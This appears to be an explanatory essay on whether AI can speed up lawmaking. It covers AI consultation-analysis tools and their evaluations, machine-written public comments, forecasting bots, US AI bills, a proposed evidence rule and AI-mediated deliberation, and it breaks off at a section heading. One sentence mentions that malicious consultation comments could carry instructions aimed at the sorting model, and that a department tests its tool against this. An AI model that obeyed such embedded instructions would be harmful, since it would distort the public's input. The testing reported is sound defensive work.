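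McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most*, reports that Senate offices can use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate about AI safety. Staff who advise senators on regulating those tools therefore can't try them at work.

### Sorting replies to a consultation

The British government runs 500 to 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors usually read a sample, list the common themes, and then mark which themes each response mentions. Consult, a tool from the government's Incubator for AI, does much of this with language models. It proposes themes for each question, policy staff edit the list, and the tool then assigns themes to every response.

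The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested how well Consult assigns themes to responses, using a consultation about disability benefits and employment support. Its 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses to 17 questions. They saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked and changed any that seemed wrong. Reviewers made no changes to 73% of the responses that were checked by a single reviewer.

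The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted, with recall (R), the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool had found:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

If Consult assigns theme A to a response and the reviewer thinks both A and C apply, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Consult's average F1 against a single reviewer was 0.816. Two reviewers who checked the same responses had an F1 of 0.710 against each other, and the Incubator concluded that Consult's mapping was at least as good as a human process.

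That conclusion is too strong for this design. Both reviewers started from Consult's answers, so if they make different corrections, each can easily end up closer to Consult than to the other, even if all their corrections are right. Experts also gave feedback on the themes between the double-checked phase and the later single-checked one, so the two scores may not refer to the same list of themes.

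A separate set of responses, submitted through a campaign website, shows more clearly how much this matters. With two reviewers per response, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them, slightly below their 0.48 against each other. With one reviewer per response, it scored about 0.86. The tool may have benefited from better themes, or the later reviewers may have been more willing to accept its answers.

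Britain's Department for Transport avoided this problem in part of its evaluation of a similar tool, which it built with the Alan Turing Institute. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a blind test, in which the human analysts never saw the tool's work, and a live test, in which they corrected it.

| Evaluation | Did people see the AI's answers first? | F1, AI against people | F1, people against each other |
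|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Consult, water industry | Yes | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| Consult, campaign responses, two reviewers | Yes | About 0.46 and 0.42 | About 0.48 |
| CAT, 11 past questions | No | 0.75 | Not given as F1 |
| CAT, seven live questions | Yes | 0.93 | Not given as F1 |

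The drop from 0.93 to 0.75 probably isn't all due to reviewers deferring to the tool, because the two tests used different questions. But 0.75 is the better guide to how the tool performs on its own. On other measures of agreement, where the department could also check how well people agreed with each other, CAT generally agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves, or better. This comparison is stronger evidence for AI sorting than Consult's higher scores.

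Small errors may also matter little for policy. In the disability consultation, correcting Consult's answers moved the common themes by an average of half a place when ranked by frequency, and only four of 140 moved more than two places. Missing themes are more serious. When CAT produced the list of themes itself, it found about 75% of the themes human analysts had identified. The department therefore tells staff to focus on checking the list, and treats a formal check of the sorting as optional.

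### Hours saved and decisions reached

The claimed savings are large. For a review of the water industry in England and Wales, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the government's announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. In the disability evaluation, checking took a median of 19 seconds per response. At that rate, the experts could check about 4,000 responses in 22 hours, so they probably checked only a sample.

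The announcement also credits Consult with helping speed up the government's decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but gives no date on which the decision would otherwise have come. The Independent Water Commission took evidence from 27 February to 23 April 2025, and the final Independent Water Commission (2025) summary of responses is dated 21 July, 89 days after the deadline. Staff had also read the stakeholder submissions in detail by hand. The British and Welsh governments then had to respond and consult again on proposals, possibly including legislation, as the Independent Water Commission's *Independent Commission for Water* notes. Consult may well have saved weeks between the two consultations, but it couldn't shorten the eight weeks allowed for responses or the second consultation.

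The government hopes that Consult will eventually save 75,000 days of staff time a year on manual analysis, or 125 to 150 working days for each of 500 to 600 consultations. A team of ten would do that much work in about three weeks, so Consult could bring a decision forward by at most that long. A trial of Microsoft's Copilot, which was estimated to save each official two weeks a year, likewise shows staff time saved and not how much sooner decisions are made.

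The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50–70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation with around 15,000 responses. The estimate is based on rough survey costs and researchers' recollections of how long such work takes, not on a timed comparison of two teams doing the same job. It also assumes that people would otherwise have analysed every response rigorously, but departments sometimes analyse only a sample of responses to the largest consultations. In those cases, AI makes the analysis more complete but saves less time.

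The effect on a whole rule is even smaller. The American rule in the example above took 48 months, including six months to read and answer comments. If sorting took two of those six months and became instantaneous, the rule would take 46 months, which is 1.04 times as fast.

Few departments can use Consult so far. In autumn 2026, the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* still told officials that the tool couldn't take on new consultations and that a wider roll-out would come in 2027.

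### Comments written by AI

People who submit comments to public consultations can use AI too. The best-known case of mass fake comments predates chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had used simple software to submit 7.7 million of them.

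Language models removed repetition, the main sign of such campaigns. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an early model to write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. He submitted 1,001 of them to the federal website, where they made up 55% of all comments received, and then asked the agency to withdraw them. When he surveyed people, their attempts to tell these comments from human ones were about as accurate as random guessing.

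In a 2020 study of lobbying by email, the Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a model that is now very old, wrote the others. The legislators' response rate was only about two percentage points lower for GPT-3's emails, so they and their staff were spending nearly as much effort on machine-written emails as on human-written ones.

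The evidence from these cases covers volume, detection and replies, but not how many extra hours officials worked or whether a rule was delayed. Sorting tools should handle volume alone fairly well, because a language model can cheaply group a million similar comments. Comments that raise new points are harder to handle, because American agencies must respond to significant ones and someone has to think about each answer.

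Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments that take a minute each to sort, and they contain 200 distinct points that take five hours each to answer. Sorting takes 167 hours and answering takes 1,000. AI could remove nearly all of the sorting. But if it also helps companies and campaigners raise 40 more points that deserve an answer, the agency has another 200 hours of work, which is more than the AI saved. The extra work delays the rule, but it isn't necessarily wasted, because some of the new points will be good ones, perhaps from people who could never have afforded a lawyer.

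Fake comments can also distort the analysis. The Incubator judges Consult partly by whether it ranks themes correctly, because it believes the most common themes shape how officials read a consultation. Even a perfect ranking would reflect the views of whoever sent in the most text. A malicious comment could also contain instructions for the model that sorts it, and the Department for Transport is testing CAT against such attacks. Checking who sent each comment would help with both problems, but it adds a step and might discourage people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

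### Comparing proposals and summarising science

Legislators also have more proposals to read than they used to. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University collected 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions that members of Congress and state legislatures had introduced between 2023 and April 2025. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, July 2026) describes a tool that could help with this volume. It scores how strongly a policy's text relates to five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. It also shows the passages behind each score.

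The team built the tool from 91 model policies and 24 interviews with experts, most of whom they found through their own contacts. To check it, they ran it on another 883 American governance documents and compared some of its classifications by hand with labels in an existing database. They did not measure whether it helped legislators understand bills sooner or make better decisions.

The scores measure only what a bill emphasises. A bill can score highly on safety because it requires tests that nobody will pay for, and several of the experts warned that a law's effects depend on funding and enforcement over many years. The weights are also a matter of judgement. Testing and evaluation makes up 25% of the safety score, for example, while protection for whistleblowers makes up 10%. Experts whom the team asked about such weights found them too abstract to criticise as numbers. Carvão and colleagues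 acknowledge these limits and publish the weights so that users can change them. The tool seems most useful for finding the 20 bills out of several hundred that an analyst should read closely.

Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025), in *Sci2Pol*, tested 13 language models on another part of an adviser's job, turning a scientific paper into a short brief for policymakers. They collected 85 papers whose authors had also written policy briefs about them. They used these and two existing datasets to make 18 tasks, including putting sentences in order, writing a whole brief and checking claims against the paper.

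Wu and colleagues found that briefs written by even the advanced models of the time left out essential findings, invented numbers or causal claims, used language too technical for the audience, and made vague recommendations with little evidence behind them. The omissions and inventions could mislead a minister who reads only the brief. Some of these problems were fairly easy to reduce. Gemma-27B, a mid-sized open model, outperformed the much larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 after the team trained it on 639 more pairs of papers and briefs.

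The study measured the quality of the written briefs, which an AI judge graded using a method designed to match expert opinion. An AI model also selected and polished the 639 training examples, so part of the gain could come from learning a style that AI judges score highly. The models are now old, and newer ones probably produce fewer made-up numbers. But even a perfect brief on one paper is a small part of policy analysis. An adviser also has to decide which of 50 papers to believe, whether results from one country apply in another, and what to recommend when the evidence is thin.

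### Forecasts and policy choices

AI has improved fastest in forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of AI systems on the same questions. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points in spring 2025. In September 2026, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before (AFP, October 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*).

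Forecast accuracy is a good measure of quality because forecasts can be checked against events. Forecasting bots could also save time. A ministry that once needed weeks to assemble a panel of forecasters can now put hundreds of questions to a bot in an afternoon. That might ease the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty of predicting a technology's effects early on, at least for effects that somebody has thought to ask about.

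Questions in forecasting contests need clear wording and a date by which everyone will know the answer. "Will the regulator fine a developer before 1 September?" meets both requirements. "Would a licensing system make AI safer?" is much harder to score, because a country either introduces licensing or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Asking forecasters to predict what happens with licensing and without it doesn't fully solve this. Countries often pass safety laws after accidents, so a forecaster could correctly predict more accidents in countries with licensing even if licensing prevents accidents.

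People can also agree on the forecast and disagree about the policy. Suppose everyone accepts that a licensing rule would cut the chance of a serious accident over the next five years from 10% to 6%, and that it would cost £2 billion. The rule is worth its cost if the harm from an accident is valued at more than £50 billion (£2 billion divided by 0.04). A minister who puts the harm at £80 billion will support it, and one who puts it at £30 billion will oppose it. Better forecasts of deaths and damage might narrow the difference, but the ministers would still have to decide how much money to spend to save a life, and whether companies or taxpayers should bear the cost. AI tools that help groups find a position they can all accept address this kind of disagreement more directly.

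### Judging which proposal is better

Advisers often have to compare proposals before anyone has tried them. TASTE, a benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), tests a similar skill using research proposals instead of policy ones. Models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs about AI safety research. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

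These results are imprecise because they come from only 92 pairs. Random guessing would average 50%, with a standard error of about five percentage points, so the best model's 60% is only about two standard errors better than guessing. Some of that lead may be luck, since several models were tested. The sample is also too small for a score somewhat below 50% to show that a newer model has worse judgement than an older one. The gap between the models and the human figure is much harder to explain by chance.

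The labels are also expert opinions. Humans match them only about three-quarters of the time, and a proposal that an expert prefers may still fail. A model that disagrees with the experts could occasionally be right, but finding out would require carrying out both projects.

TASTE casts doubt on the assumption that a model which is excellent at mathematics or forecasting will also be good at ranking ideas, but it does not measure the quality of policy advice. Choosing between two policies depends more on public values, budgets and politics than choosing between two experiments does, so it could be harder for a model. However, ministers rarely need a model to choose an option unaided. They could ask it for the strongest objections to each option, and a model that is mediocre at ranking ideas might still be good at that.

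Feedback may explain part of the difference. Thousands of forecasting questions resolve every year, so developers soon learn whether a change to their bot has helped. Policy advice seldom proves clearly right or wrong. A government could start to collect this feedback by recording what its human and AI advisers each recommended, what they expected to happen, and what then happened. For most laws, though, the results would take years to appear.

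## Agreement, consent and the uses of delay

A government with a clear draft and sound advice can still fail to pass a law because someone whose consent it needs refuses. Political scientists call each person or body that can block a law a veto point. If getting past veto points takes most of the time, tools for drafting and analysis speed up only the shorter part of the process.

### Why a better report may not change a vote

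A bill in the US Congress can be blocked at many points. Committees can decline to approve it, and the leaders of each chamber can decline to schedule a vote. In the Senate, most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 members to end debate. The president can then veto the bill, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Ellen Immergut's *Health Politics* (1992) used veto points to explain why Sweden, France and Switzerland ended up with different health insurance systems. Swiss doctors, for example, could threaten to force a referendum on laws they disliked. George Tsebelis generalised the idea in *Veto Players* (2002), arguing that large policy changes become harder as more players must agree and as their aims diverge.

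Suppose AI policy runs from 0 (no special rules) to 10 (a licence for every advanced model), and current law is at 2. Each player accepts only bills that are closer to their ideal than current law is. The House wants 6, so it accepts anything between 2 and 10. The senator whose vote would end the debate wants 4 and accepts anything between 2 and 6. The president wants 1 and accepts only bills below 2, so no bill satisfies all three.

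Suppose an excellent report on AI risk comes out. If it moves the House from 6 to 8, nothing changes, because the House wasn't the obstacle. If it moves the president from 1 to 1.8, he still rejects every bill that the others want. A stricter law can pass only if the report moves him past 2. At 3, for instance, he would accept anything up to 4. Analysis can therefore matter a great deal, but only when it moves the player who is blocking the bill far enough to accept a stricter law.

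A crisis can change what everyone wants at once. If all three players suddenly want 7 or more, they will prefer almost any stricter bill to current law, and they can agree on one within days. They will also accept a fairly bad bill, because the alternative is to do nothing.

### Laws that passed within days

Three emergency laws, all passed without help from language models, show how fast legislatures can go.

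| Law | Introduced | Became law | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CARES Act, on pandemic relief | 19 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 8 |
| UK Coronavirus Act | 19 March 2020 | 25 March 2020 | 6 |
| UK Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act | 14 July 2014 | 17 July 2014 | 3 |

The CARES Act committed about $2.2 trillion, and the Senate passed its text of some 880 pages by 96 votes to 0. Official records date the bill to January 2019 because Congress put the text into an unrelated House bill from that month. Congress can evidently write a very long law in about a week if its members agree to pass one.

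Some of the work was done before the official start, though. British officials had prepared a draft bill for an influenza pandemic after an exercise in 2016, and they built on it in 2020. The 2014 law, which required phone and internet companies to keep customer data, was a response to a European court ruling from April of that year. The government took 97 days to introduce a bill, and the main party leaders had agreed to support it before Parliament saw it. Parliament then took three days, or 3% of the total time since the ruling.

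The British pandemic bill is also the best argument here for drafting tools. When agreement arrives suddenly, a government with a draft ready can act on it without having to improvise. AI could make it easier to keep such drafts for many possible emergencies and to update them as other laws change. But that would help only with the few laws that pass because of a crisis.

Later reviews found serious faults. In June 2020 the Government Accountability Office reported that the US government had sent almost 1.1 million relief payments, worth nearly $1.4 billion, to people who had died. In 2023 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration estimated that more than $200 billion in pandemic loans and grants, some of it from later laws, had gone to potentially fraudulent applicants. The agency put likely fraud at $36 billion. David Autor and colleagues, in *The $800 Billion Paycheck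 Protection Program* (2022), found that only 23% to 34% of that programme's money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. They attributed the poor targeting largely to the government's lack of administrative systems to direct the money better. More time for debate in March 2020 would not have supplied those systems.

In Britain, the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 charges under the Coronavirus Act and found that all of them were wrong. Police had used a power over potentially infectious people without evidence that those charged might be infectious. Ministers had also made the separate lockdown regulations in a hurry, but only 12 of 187 charges under them were wrong, so haste can't be the whole explanation. The High Court found the data retention law's main section unlawful exactly a year after the law passed.

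A mistake in the American tax law of 2017 gives a clearer test of whether disagreement or drafting slows legislation. Congress passed the law 48 days after its introduction. It meant to let shops and restaurants deduct the cost of renovations immediately, but the text left out a few words, so businesses had to spread the deduction over 39 years. Tax lawyers noticed within weeks, and hardly anyone disputed what the text should have said. The correction still took 27 months, until the CARES Act, because Democrats had little reason to repair a law that had passed without their votes. A perfect drafting tool might have prevented the mistake but couldn't have sped up the correction.

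### Three proposals in Congress

By September 2026, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). House committees had approved 11 of them over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Leaders can stop a bill without voting against it by never scheduling a vote, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they oppose it or have other priorities.

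The main dispute in the House was over state laws. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains. In return, the largest developers would have faced audits twice a year. The draft was 269 pages long, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a new bill, the FRONTIER Act, which also sought uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

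*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for regulating frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
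|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |
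| Republican sponsors | None formally | None | One |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, set limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

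Events probably did more than new analysis to change what legislators would accept. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, citing the summer's AI incidents and whistleblower accounts, to ask for binding standards, compulsory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. Each change to a bill can lose one supporter while winning another. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking. Nothing published establishes that the change on state laws is the reason.

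Writing the SAFE AI Act has been the quick part. Its three sponsors released an outline on 19 November. Beyer said then that they were still seeking input on the text and that Congress had to act swiftly and "get it right", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors published the full text 13 days later, on 2 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service, though they had surely started writing it before the outline came out.

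Most of the bill's measures would then start after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the period runs from enactment and Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would apply from the middle of 2028. Instant drafting would have saved less than two weeks. If AI were advancing three times as fast as before, those 18 months would bring four and a half years of progress at the old pace. The delay could still be useful, because a new regulator has to hire evaluators and write its standards. AI tools might shorten that work, but the measures would start sooner only if Congress wrote an earlier date into the law or let the regulator choose one.

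Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in minutes, but they have to collect the votes again. Democrats will control the new Congress, so different leaders will decide which bills get a vote. This change in leadership could affect the three proposals more than any improvement in their wording.

### A rule on AI evidence

American federal courts have spent more than three years on the narrower question of how to test the reliability of software output offered as evidence without an expert. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's opinion to rest on reliable methods, including when the expert used software to reach it. It isn't clear whether the rule also covers output introduced by someone who isn't an expert, such as an employee who ran a facial recognition search but doesn't know how the software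 works. A proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's tests to such output.

Any change to these rules must get past an advisory committee, a standing committee, the Judicial Conference (the body of judges that sets policy for the federal courts) and the Supreme Court, and Congress can then block it. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the dates. The advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department opposed. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026. In May 2026 the committee chose not to recommend the rule yet, and in June the standing committee sent it back for more study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

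The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had plenty of text and analysis. Its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) for the May meeting runs to 355 pages and includes a memorandum of more than 60 pages on this proposal. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, writes that its reporter (the scholar who drafts for it) had prepared several alternative versions. The disagreements described in Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) are about whether the courts need a rule at all, how much evidence it should cover, and whether AI output should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it.

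The Justice Department objected that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal dealt with speculative future needs. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that courts would start to question ordinary location data and surveillance footage. Others worried that poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports objections from judges as well as lawyers.

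AI might help settle one part of this dispute, which is factual. Some commenters said there was no problem yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association answered that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. A model that searched a large sample of court records could estimate how often this happens. The estimate could remove one reason for waiting, though it would not tell the committee how to treat poorer litigants. The committee planned a symposium for October 2026 that would cover whether the rule is needed at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* by LCJ, a group that seeks changes to civil litigation.

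A second proposal before the same committee ran into a veto point even though there was hardly any public disagreement about it. The change to Rule 609 would make it harder for prosecutors to tell a jury about a defendant's past convictions. It drew 15 public comments, all but one strongly in favour. The committee approved it 7–2 in May 2026, with the Justice Department voting for it. Then the Judicial Conference's executive arm intervened and the department abruptly withdrew its support, according to Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag*. A better summary of the comments would not have prevented the intervention or the withdrawal.

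Courts elsewhere may move sooner. Ontario's civil rules committee expected to have a text on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

A finished draft can still fail for lack of agreement. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Members of the European Parliament have since asked for it back, but the Commission was still defending the withdrawal in October 2026 (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

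### What delay is for

Delay can improve a law. Most commenters on Rule 707 found the term "machine-generated" evidence too broad, so the committee changed it to evidence produced by artificial intelligence. It also added a requirement to warn the other side. The AI Act's long negotiations gave legislators time to add the chapter on general-purpose models. If they had finished in 2022, they would have had to amend the law almost immediately.

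Delay also gives the losing side a chance to be heard. Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), based on interviews with people in Chicago, found that people accept decisions against them more readily when they think the procedure was fair. That could make a slower law more effective, because companies and citizens who accept it will need less policing. But Tyler's finding is about fairness, and a long process isn't always fair. People who felt properly heard in a month might accept the result as readily as they would after a year. It is much less certain that they would feel heard if a language model sorted their comments.

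The political theorist William Scheuerman argues in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) that the separation of powers assigns a different pace to each branch. Legislatures deliberate slowly about general rules for the future, while the executive responds quickly to events. When society and the economy accelerate, power tends to move to the executive because it can act in time. This shift concerns Scheuerman, who wants to reform democratic institutions, including legislatures, so that they can cope with a faster society.

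American AI policy in 2026 fits this pattern. While Congress debated, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which according to Hashim and colleagues would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. The executive branch has acted sooner because fewer people had to agree, but a later president could drop the practice just as quickly.

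Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, is more concerned with who is responsible for a decision. On 4 November 2026 she told members that drafting an amendment with AI "cannot replace fundamentally the constructive debate with a colleague" (Griera, 2026, *Metsola tells MEPs not to rely on AI when drafting laws*). She says members must remain personally responsible for every legislative decision (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*). She also wants Parliament to be open about its use of AI so that voters can hold members to account.

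Officials at the same event described a growing number of AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that don't exist. In one case, an AI tool gave a member wrong legal advice, and Parliament's lawyers needed two days to disprove it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*). Nobody has published how often this happens, but if one answer in a hundred caused this much work, and one lawyer spent 16 hours on it, the tool would have to save nearly ten minutes per answer to break even.

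Parliament's staff already have to label work they produce with AI, but members don't. New guidelines will ask members to disclose it and check the results. Making this binding may require changing Parliament's rules of procedure, which has to go through another committee. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports that on 12 November members voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution saying that AI should not replace human political responsibility. They also accepted in the resolution that AI could support lawmaking, for instance by helping to evaluate and simplify existing laws.

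*The 30-Day problem*, an essay by Lorna Enow, a master's student at Oxford, defends democratic procedure against the fear that authoritarian governments can adopt AI faster because they skip debate and judicial review. Enow sees an example of this fear in the Pentagon's January 2026 requirement that its organisations deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. She replies that slow processes often reveal risks that rushed ones miss, and points to Chinese COVID-tracking apps whose false positives left people stuck in lockdown with no effective way to challenge the result.

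Enow's comparison has limits. The 30-day order is about using a product, and a government could buy software quickly while taking years to pass laws. She also chooses examples that suit her case, and democracies have made bad systems slowly. But she rejects a choice of "speed or democracy" and offers a practical alternative. Elected representatives would set broad limits, and expert bodies would make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit and review. Legislators would then have to agree once on the limits and the procedure, instead of on every decision.

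### Delay that protects no one

Someone who supports careful deliberation can still object that much delay involves no deliberation. A bill that has left committee can wait for a floor vote without anyone hearing witnesses or correcting the text, and an agency may set a rule aside for months because its staff are busy. A useful test is what people do with the time. Six months of comment on Rule 707 led to a better draft, but Congress learned nothing new during the 27-month wait to correct the tax law.

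Waiting also isn't neutral when the technology keeps changing, because a veto on a new rule leaves the old law to cover much more capable systems. Senator Schiff makes this argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), saying that Congress failed to act on social media and on foreign interference online, and in effect left the companies to regulate themselves. The precedent supports his point that inaction does harm. It doesn't show that any particular law would have worked, and a bad early law might have gained defenders of its own.

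Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, accepts that courts and legislatures are meant to move deliberately but worries that unsafe practices will continue in the meantime. In *Law at the speed of innovation*, she suggests a specialised tribunal for AI disputes. One of her models is the commission that has decided workplace safety cases since the 1970s. Judges who understood the technology could settle concrete cases sooner than generalists with crowded dockets, and legislators would not have to foresee every problem.

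A tribunal with compulsory powers would need an act of Congress, so it would face the same veto points as other AI laws. Dominguez Braswell also describes versions that need less agreement. Companies could consent to use the tribunal for private disputes, or existing courts could ask it technical questions without being bound by the answers. These versions would be easier to set up but would have less effect on a company that didn't want to take part.

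### Whether AI can speed up agreement

AI could help people who disagree to reach agreement. The best-known system tested for this is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and described in *Science* in October 2024. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues ran experiments in which small groups, totalling 5,734 people in Britain, discussed divisive questions such as immigration, Brexit and the minimum wage.

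Each person first wrote an opinion privately. A language model then produced many candidate statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings to simulate an election and showed the group the winning statement. Members criticised it, the system used their criticisms to revise it, and the group chose between the versions.

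Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time, and independent judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative. After the discussion, agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, roughly as if four people in every hundred had changed sides on an evenly split question. The revised statements gave noticeable weight to minority criticisms. Results were broadly similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

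The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the 56% figure doesn't show that the system beats a professional negotiator. Today's models would presumably write better statements than the one tested. The larger limit is that the result had no consequences for participants, who didn't have to answer to voters or a party and could endorse a sentence about immigration without giving up anything. Agreeing on a general statement is also easier than agreeing on a clause that decides who pays. None of the groups made a binding decision, so the experiments did not test whether AI mediation could speed one up.

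Later and larger exercises came closer to government. In early 2025, almost 8,000 residents in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, took part in an online consultation about the area's next 25 years. They submitted thousands of ideas and voted on one another's, and an AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit summarised the results. At least 80% of voters agreed on more than half of the ideas. The consultation helped local leaders see where people already agreed, but it wasn't a vote on a budget or a law.

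The strongest link to a binding decision comes from Taiwan. In March 2024, its digital ministry asked about 450 citizens to discuss online fraud, much of which used fake celebrity advertisements. They met in small video groups on a Stanford University platform, where software managed speaking turns and encouraged quieter people to talk. Less than four months later, in July, Taiwan's legislature passed a fraud prevention law that required large platforms to verify advertisers, as participants had wanted. But fraud was already a pressing and unpopular problem, the legislature was free to refuse, and there is no way to know how long the law would have taken without the assembly. The software also ran the discussion but did not propose the compromise.

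AI might contribute more by finding trades. Suppose one party values compulsory audits at +5 and a ban on state AI laws at −3, and the other values them at −2 and +4. Each party would veto the other's preferred measure if it were proposed alone, but a package of both gives each a gain of 2. People can find this trade unaided when there are only two issues, but with 200 provisions and dozens of members, software could search far more combinations than any negotiator. People who want governments to fund negotiation tools hope for such gains.

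The June draft in Congress was roughly such a package, with audits for developers and a three-year freeze on state laws, and it failed at once. An AI mediator could have predicted that only if House Democrats had told it truthfully how much they valued state laws. Negotiators have good reasons to exaggerate how much a concession would hurt them, and they may not trust a system chosen by another party or by an AI company with an interest in the bill. A member who privately accepts the trade also has to defend it to voters, who may see only what the member gave up.

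## How fast people and institutions learn to use AI

Schools and offices can often adapt without waiting for a new law. If AI helped people learn faster and organisations adopted it quickly, society could adapt a good deal while legislators were still debating new laws.

Education has the best evidence because researchers can randomly assign access to AI and compare results, but there still isn't much of it. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence among more than 800 relevant to schools. By November, an update from the same Stanford group, the AI Hub for Education (2026), covered 52.

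### Faster lessons

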